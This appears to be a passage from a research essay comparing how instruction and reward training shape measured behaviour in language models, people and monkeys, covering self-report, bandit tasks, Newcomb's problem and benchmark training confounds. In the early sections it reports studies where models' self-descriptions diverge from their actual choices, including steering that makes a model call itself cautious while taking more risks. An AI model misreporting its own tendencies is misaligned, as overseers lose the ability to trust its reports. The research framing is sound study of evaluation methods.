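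Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this training with Gemma-2-9B. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on called a low-rank adapter:

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the input to one part of the network, h is its output and W is the matrix of original weights. Training changes only the matrices A and B. The constant α sets the adapter's strength (it is not a learning rate here), and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. With r = 1, the adapter can move the output only along one line, by an amount that depends on the input.

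The model answered questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. With a rank-1 adapter in one layer, all of its answers reflected the training. A much larger adapter gave the same result, and so did a steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity.

Training may produce these results by making risk-related answers more probable, which would affect both the model's choice between lotteries and its answer to "risk or safety?". The model would not need to examine its own choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* instead interprets the self-descriptions as evidence that the models have access to their own internal workings.

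That paper also describes a harder test by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. The models could later report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. If training makes a model value a flat's size three times as much as its location, a general leaning towards one word would not be enough for the model to report that ratio. This result is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the one-word answers about risk.

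Models that describe themselves accurately after such training may still predict their own behaviour poorly in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations of tendencies such as giving in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28, so they seemed to be describing typical AI behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was trying to predict.

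*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that choices and self-descriptions can diverge. The researchers applied steering vectors to four open models without changing their weights. Some vectors came from differences in a model's internal activity between its own cautious and risky choices. Others came from descriptions of people or from instructions to take risks. The researchers measured risk-taking with a card task and a balloon task, and self-description with two questionnaires.

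The table shows the median effect of each kind of vector, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers treated effects above 3.5 as reliable.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
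| Instructions to take risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Only the instructions reliably changed both, but 68% of their effect on choices disappeared when the researchers removed surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities.

The first row seems to conflict with the result from Betley and colleagues, because vectors from risky choices barely changed self-description. One reason may be that these vectors were very specific to their task, since a vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect on choices in the other. Fine-tuning on many lotteries may produce a more general change. The questions also differed. The fine-tuned models answered questions about lotteries or risk in general, while the questionnaires covered personality and a range of risky activities.

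Training on choices can therefore change a model's stated preference, but asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Kocielnik and colleagues combined vectors so that models described themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or as risk-seeking while taking fewer.

### Stating a strategy and following it

A model can also work out the right strategy and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with bandit problems, in which the model repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payoffs. The prompt lists its earlier choices and their rewards.

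A standard strategy for such problems, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score. In its textbook form, the score is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has averaged 0.5 over 15 presses and the blue one 0.2 over 5. Their scores are 1.13 and 1.29, so the strategy presses blue. An unpressed button has an unlimited bonus, so the strategy presses it first.

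Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them for 50 presses in each of 64 problems. In 87% of its written calculations, the right button had the highest score. But after a correct calculation, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, called the greedy action, 58% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.

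Ignoring the calculation did not always reduce the model's reward much. With 20 buttons, trying each one once uses 40% of the 50 presses. Over those 50 presses, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than UCB, although Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. The 21% therefore measures how often the model followed the instruction, but does not directly measure how much reward it lost.

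*STOCKTAKE* (2026) criticises earlier evidence for this "knowing-doing gap" on similar grounds. It argues that researchers must compare the model with a strategy that has exactly the same information to find out how much the gap harms performance. Its benchmark gives a score of 0 for ignoring the available warning signs and 1 for matching an ideal reasoner who sees only those signs. It also measures separately how late a model detects a problem and whether it then acts.

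Schmied and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train two smaller models, Gemma2 2B and 9B. The models wrote out their reasoning before each press, and training favoured the reasoning and actions that earned more reward. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward than before training. The table shows other changes in the 2B model.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
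|---|---|---|
| Share of ten buttons tried in 50 presses | 40% | about 52% |
| Choices of the most frequent action in a short history | 70% | 35% |
| Average tic-tac-toe result against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average tic-tac-toe result against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0 |

Adding a bonus point during training for trying a new button also raised the share of buttons the model tried from about 50% to about 70%. But the largest improvement came from having the models try every button at the start. Gemma2 27B then performed almost as well as UCB, so its main weakness was that it explored too little, rather than that it couldn't use the results.

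According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model but trained only the two smaller models. The main results for the trained models cover exploration and reward, not how often the models followed a correct calculation with the matching press.

*PaperGuide* (2026) made that comparison on a similar task with three options. Its 7B agent acted on 50.3% of its correct calculations, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference is modest, since random choice would match the calculation a third of the time. Both models calculated correctly in less than 17% of steps, so their main difficulty was working out the answer.

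Writing out the reasoning helped even though the models often failed to follow it. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model without written reasoning, it barely matched its untrained performance with reasoning. But a model can follow a strategy without stating it. After supervised fine-tuning on UCB's choices, the 2B model performed about as well as UCB, whether or not the training examples included reasoning. This ability would not show up in a test where the model only has to give an explanation.

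Even the names of the options can influence a model that learns from feedback. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that informative names made models explore less. This helped when the names matched the rewards but did serious harm when they did not, much as a false instruction misleads people. Naming buttons by colour should reduce this problem, but a model may also have learned associations with colours.

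### Newcomb's problem

Reward training can also lead an agent to a different answer than reading about the problem would. The clearest theoretical example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. An accurate predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

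*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two seemingly valid ways to reason that Nozick described. Someone who takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty, which favours taking only that box. But the predictor has already made its decision, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between maximising expected utility and dominance, the principle of choosing an option that is better in every case.

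Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, asked what a learner would do if it had only rewards to go on. In their version, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor responds to the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The average rewards are

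One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Overall: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Suppose the learner takes one box 80% of the time. Taking one box then earns 8 on average and taking both earns 13, so the learner shifts towards taking both. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often. By the time the learner takes one box only 20% of the time, taking both still earns more than taking one, 7 against 2, but the learner's overall average has dropped from 9 to 6. A learner that always takes both boxes earns 5, half of what it would earn by always taking one.

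Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for learners that keep a value for each action, like the Q used throughout this research. If such a learner keeps exploring, its values become accurate in the long run, and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimated value, then it can settle only on what they call a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

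This result requires exploration. A learner that stopped exploring while it was taking one box could keep doing so and earn 10 each time, because it would never find out that taking both boxes yielded 15 under its current policy.

The result reverses if the predictor responds to the act itself. Suppose it correctly predicts each choice with probability c, and the learner cannot surprise it by choosing at random. The averages become

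One box: 10c

Both boxes: 5c + 15(1 − c) = 15 − 10c

With c = 0.9, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so the same learning rule now leads to taking one box. This holds whenever c is above 0.75. With Nozick's much larger prize in the opaque box, an accuracy just above 50% would be enough to produce the same result.

The predictor can respond to the learner's act or to its policy. If it responds to the act, taking both boxes on a given trial makes the opaque box likely to be empty on that trial. If it responds to the policy, one unusual choice has no such effect, and the box becomes more likely to be empty only as the policy shifts toward taking both boxes. Bell and colleagues consider the policy version more realistic for AI, because someone with access to a program's code could know how likely it is to take each action without knowing which one it will randomly select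 next.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen found in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that standard learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility in this kind of problem. The calculation gives the same solution when the predictor of the act is accurate.

Neither result determines what an agent would answer if someone described the problem to it. A language model could learn from rewards to take both boxes, yet recommend taking one box when given a written description, because its training text contains arguments about the problem. Its written answer would then be a poor guide to the policy it learned from rewards.

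The proof also does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and which Schmied and colleagues used to train their language models. A simple policy-gradient method would probably make the same mistake, because it also compares the rewards of the two actions under the current policy. It would calculate an advantage of 5 for taking both boxes without accounting for how changing the policy affects the predictor.

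Rewards sometimes come from an overseer's judgement instead of from the boxes. Oesterheld (2019) shows that an agent's behaviour can then depend on how the overseer calculates expected value. For example, an overseer who treats the contents as already fixed would always score taking both boxes 5 points higher than taking one. An overseer who treats the choice as evidence about a 90% accurate prediction would give 9 points for one box and 6 for both.

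Bell and colleagues compare the problem to a self-driving car that learns how carefully to drive. If the car alternates randomly between careful and aggressive days, other drivers cannot tell which day it is, so the trial measures the effect of each style under the same traffic conditions. Once many cars always drive carefully, other drivers may learn to cut them off. Careful driving would then take longer and prevent fewer accidents than it did in the trial.

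## How can a comparison be fair when the subjects were taught differently?

A researcher can find out how much of a difference in results comes from the teaching by using both instruction and experience with at least one kind of subject. Researchers can also make the subjects' preparation more alike, for example by training people without words or by fine-tuning every AI model on the same data before a test. Each approach has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

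### Separating the subject from the teaching

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether monkeys take more risks than people. (The figures here are invented.) People who read the odds choose a gamble in 35% of trials, and monkeys that learned from rewards choose it in 70%. The researcher then trains a second group of people the same way as the monkeys, and they gamble in 55% of trials.

| | Told the odds | Trained with outcomes |
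|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 55% |
| Monkeys | Unknown | 70% |

The difference between the trained monkeys and the people who read the odds has two parts:

70 − 35 = (55 − 35) + (70 − 55) = 20 + 15

Twenty points come from the change in teaching and 15 from the change in species. Without the second group of people, the researcher might have attributed all 35 points to the change in species.

Both parts depend on the 55%, so any error in that figure makes one part too large and the other too small. If it came from 30 people whose individual rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either way. The species difference could then be anywhere from about 8 to 22 points, even if the other two figures were exact.

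Training may also affect monkeys and people differently, which statisticians call an interaction. Let x be the percentage of trials in which monkeys would gamble if someone could tell them the odds. The interaction is

(70 − x) − (55 − 35) = 50 − x

If x were 50, training would add 20 points in both species, and the species would differ by 15 points with either method. If x were 35, monkeys and people would choose alike when told the odds and differ only after training. If x were 65, the species would differ by 30 points when told the odds, twice as much as after training. Since nobody can tell a monkey the odds, the 15 points describe only how the species differ after training. The earlier estimate that teaching explains a quarter to a third of the difference between people and rhesus monkeys has the same limit.

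Researchers who compare two language models can test both models under both teaching methods. They can state the odds in each model's prompt, train a copy of each model on outcomes, and calculate the interaction between model and teaching method.

### Teaching people without words

The most direct remedy is to put people through the same procedure as the animals. In *The Importance of a Truly Comparative Methodology for Comparative Psychology*, Smith, Watzek and Brosnan (2018) recommend that researchers who adapt a human task for animals also try the adapted version on people, which they call "back-testing". They suggest giving people little or no verbal instruction in at least one condition, possibly alongside a condition with the usual instructions.

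In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a prize and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse very unequal offers, but chimpanzees in several adapted versions of the game never refused any. When two research teams back-tested the adapted versions by giving them to people, the people never refused either, so the chimpanzees' results no longer suggested a difference between the species. Smith and colleagues suggest that familiarity may partly explain why people didn't refuse, because in one of these studies the players knew each other and played repeatedly, whereas people in the usual game face an anonymous stranger once.

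Back-testing can also cast doubt on an apparent similarity between species. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys responded differently to the same decision depending on whether it looked like a gain or a loss, as people do in the original human task. People given the monkeys' version by another laboratory showed no sign of this bias. The monkeys' behaviour may therefore have a different cause from the human bias it resembles.

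The main risk of removing verbal instructions is that people may misunderstand the task. Smith and colleagues think this could be a larger problem for people than for animals, because people are used to instructions. Participants can also still use language when the experimenter doesn't. In the Assurance game, only about 20% of human pairs settled on Stag, the better choice, when they played with tokens. In the later computer version, nearly 80% of 27 pairs did. The partners were alone in a room this time, and every pair talked, but the pairs that settled on Hare, the poorer choice, were the only ones that didn't talk about the game.

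An adapted task can also favour one species by accident, for instance if it includes extra training or simpler steps. Researchers can check for this by giving both versions to both species. Cleaner fish did much better than capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans on a foraging task designed for the fish. When researchers changed the cues to suit monkeys, the monkeys did almost as well as the fish. The fish did equally well with both sets of cues, so the original gap seems to have come mostly from cues that were unfamiliar to the primates.

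### Matching symbols, outcomes and practice

If monkeys learn by trial and error what odds coloured bars show, people can learn the same way. Elston and colleagues taught students in Tübingen this way. But students who have seen download progress bars may guess what a half-filled bar means, an advantage monkeys don't have. Arbitrary pictures would prevent such guesses, but both species would have to learn each new picture from scratch.

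The amount of practice is harder to match. According to Garcia and colleagues, monkey experiments and behavioural economics differ by a factor of roughly 100 in both the number of trials per subject and the number of subjects. Monkey studies often have fewer than five animals, each making very many choices. Averaging many choices from a few subjects gives the same result as averaging a few choices from many subjects only if behaviour is ergodic, meaning that the average over time equals the average over individuals. Psychological processes do not seem to be ergodic.

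Suppose every subject gambles 60% of the time at first and 40% after long practice. An experiment with one choice per subject would measure a rate of 60%, while one with thousands of choices per subject would measure a rate close to 40%. The two groups would seem to differ in their taste for risk even if they were identical.

Even the same number of outcomes may not teach two subjects equally well. Under the rule for Q, a learner who starts at zero has on average covered this fraction of the distance to the expected value after n outcomes:

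1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

After ten outcomes, a learner with a rate of 0.3 has covered 97% of the distance, and one with a rate of 0.1 has covered 65%. The slower learner needs about 34 outcomes to reach 97%. A researcher therefore has to choose between giving everyone the same amount of practice and training everyone to the same standard. Training to the same standard makes subjects' later choices easier to compare, but it hides how quickly they learned. If some subjects never reach the standard and the researcher drops them, the remaining group may no longer be typical.

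Researchers can also show every subject the same sequence of outcomes. This has the same drawback as the matched-sample experiments with people, because subjects no longer control their own search.

Pike and colleagues list existing advice that researchers who give tasks to several species should use non-verbal stimuli and few verbal instructions, match the number of trials, the timing and the responses, and analyse the data in the same way. But they warn against making tasks merely look alike. In the Morris water maze, for example, a rodent has to find its way through a pool of water. A virtual-reality version for people looks similar, but people and rodents may still rely on spatial strategies to different extents.

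Some mismatches may even improve a comparison. Few well-fed volunteers would work hard for small amounts of food, and money would not motivate a rat. Rewarding people with money and rats with food may therefore motivate the two species more equally than giving both the same reward.

### Testing on new problems

Training can teach a subject which symbol to choose without teaching it anything about odds. An experimenter can check for this by presenting new problems after training and withholding the outcomes, so that subjects must rely on what they have already learned.

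Animals may stop working if they get no reward, but experimenters can include a few unrewarded trials. Pike and colleagues describe a task in which rodents learned to press a lever after a tone associated with a good event, and not to press it after one associated with a burst of noise. The experimenters then played intermediate tones without rewards and recorded how often the animals pressed. Researchers have used versions of this task with starlings, honeybees, fruit flies, macaques and people.

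In a similar test of risk preference, an experimenter could train both species on bars that are 20%, 50% and 80% full, then add occasional unrewarded choices with bars that are 35% and 65% full. There could be only a few of these choices, or subjects would learn that the new bars never earn a reward. With so few trials the results would be noisy, and a subject that avoided the new bars might dislike unfamiliar symbols rather than risk.

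### Practice for the test in language models

Language models also differ in how much their training has prepared them for a test, and these differences are often hard to see because many developers do not publish their training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what they call training on the test task, which means using knowledge about a type of test when training a model, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They distinguish this from training on the test's own questions, which researchers regard as cheating.

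They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computing power used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Below the point c, models score no better than chance, and r is that chance score. α (not a learning rate here) is the gain in accuracy from extra computing power. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones with the same computing power.

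The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Models with more computing power still scored higher, so this does not mean that models had stopped improving.

To check the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on the test task. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without the extra training, a lead much like that of the newer models. This lead also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups further.

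The question format also mattered. In a multiple-choice format, the prompt includes all the options and the model picks one. In a cloze format, the prompt includes only the question, and the researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability. The table shows the difference between newer and older models, in percentage points, on MMLU and two other tests.

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
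|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11 | 0.9 |

The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they did not seem to know more than older ones with the same computing power.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the progress of current ones. Researchers have since used the method for other comparisons. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests and measured how similarly the tests ranked them. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two tests then put a pair of models in the same order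 88% of the time, up from 76%.

Better agreement between tests does not prove that the new rankings are more useful. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and models with more pretraining compute scored higher on it. The tests may agree partly because they all now measure pretraining compute. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and all the models came out before 2025, so the result may not hold for current systems.

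The method is also difficult in practice. Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,464 models, one for each combination of model and test. Many tests no longer come with training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The choice of training data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematical datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points.

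Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a correct answer. The model first practises on that example through reinforcement learning. It then answers each test question repeatedly, and the training program rewards the answer the model gives most often, without using the correct answers to these questions. When half of the questions were held back from practice, models scored almost as well on those as on the ones they had practised.

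The researchers applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions originally scored 27 points higher on average, but most of this lead disappeared when every model received the same practice. The original scores came from other papers, so different testing conditions may explain some of the change. Versions trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept their lead.

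A comparison between models and people can unfairly favor either side. On a test of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel found that models scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to that of doctors after practice. The early scores may understate the models' ability because the format was new to them. But the models practiced on the test's own cases, so their later scores may overstate it unless the doctors could practice on those cases too.

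The human score needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias called "anthropofabulation", judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. For instance, someone who assumed that people would naturally coordinate on Stag would have judged monkeys against a standard that most human pairs did not meet when tested with tokens.

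### Does training create the ability it is meant to reveal?

The main objection to equal training is that it may create the ability the researcher wants to measure. Two students who get the same score after a month of lessons did not necessarily know the same amount beforehand. Similarly, older models that catch up after training on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned both mathematics and the format of the test.

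This objection is stronger for mathematics than for general knowledge. Wang and Heckel say the training data for MMLU are mostly reading-comprehension questions, which should teach a model little about the many subjects MMLU covers. The cloze results are even better evidence, because the newer models' lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when the researchers changed only the test's format and did no training.

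Zhang and colleagues offer another argument that fine-tuning reveals differences that already exist. Before fine-tuning, they ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among models that had received only pretraining, this ranking agreed well with the later rankings on the fine-tuned tests (average τ of 0.78). Among models that had also learned to follow instructions, agreement was only 0.51, so the argument is weaker for the kind of model most people use.

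The objection also applies to rewarding a model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six out of ten attempts. After practice, it may answer correctly almost every time. It has learned no new facts from an answer key, but it has become more reliable, which a user would reasonably call an improvement. If its most common answer is wrong, practice will make it wrong more consistently. The fine-tuned versions had also practised mathematics, many of them through reinforcement learning. When the original model catches up through similar practice, it may have acquired part of the same skill. In that case, the fine-tuned versions' earlier lead came from more than familiarity with the test.

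To investigate why two models' scores differ, a researcher can train one copy of each model on the tested subject and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated material in the same format. If the unrelated training closes the gap, familiarity with the format is a good explanation. If only training in the tested subject closes it, the models probably differed in knowledge or skill. Testing after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would also help, since a gap that closes after ten examples is unlikely to reflect a large difference in knowledge.

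A second objection is that subjects may not understand the same procedure equally well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a difference in behaviour reflects a real difference in capacity and when it is superficial. Competence is what a person or system is capable of, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Someone who knows the answer but misreads the question performs badly despite being competent.

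In one experiment, two capuchin monkeys had to pull bars at the same time to trigger a switch that released food. They pulled just as often when no partner was there, which suggested that they did not understand cooperation. In another experiment, capuchins pulled bars to move a tray of food towards them, and they could feel the tray become too heavy when their partner let go. These monkeys did seem to understand the partner's role, but they failed when researchers gave them a task with levers that triggered a juice dispenser.

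If the researchers had compared capuchins with another species using only the switch, the procedure would have been the same for both, but the result could have depended on which species understood switches. Failure on one version of a task is therefore weak evidence that a species lacks an ability. Success can also mislead, because the subject may have found a shortcut. Success is more convincing when the subject also solves new problems.

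### Matching the method to the question

To measure a first response to a stated risk, a researcher should describe the odds and withhold feedback, because training would replace that response. For the same reason, a company that plans to use a language model without changing it should test it as released, with the prompt its users will see. Zhang and colleagues recommend this direct test for judging whether a model is ready to use.

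To find subjects' best performance, a researcher should give them enough preparation and more than one version of the task. In the computer version of the Assurance game, seven of eight capuchin pairs settled on Stag when the second player could see the first player's choice, but none did when it was hidden. A researcher who tried only the harder version could have concluded that capuchins can't coordinate. Giving language models equal fine-tuning helps a developer choose which one to adapt to a new job.

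A study of behaviour after long exposure, such as how people drive after years on the road or how an AI agent acts after extensive training with rewards, should give subjects many choices, each followed by its outcome. The researcher should report how choices change over time, because a single average can hide a large shift between the first trials and the last.

To support a general claim about a species or a model, a researcher can use both methods and report each result separately, though this takes more time and more subjects. Someone who has read the odds can no longer discover them by trial and error, so researchers need either separate groups or to run the version without a description first. Language models don't have this problem if researchers can copy the original weights and start each version of the test with a fresh copy.
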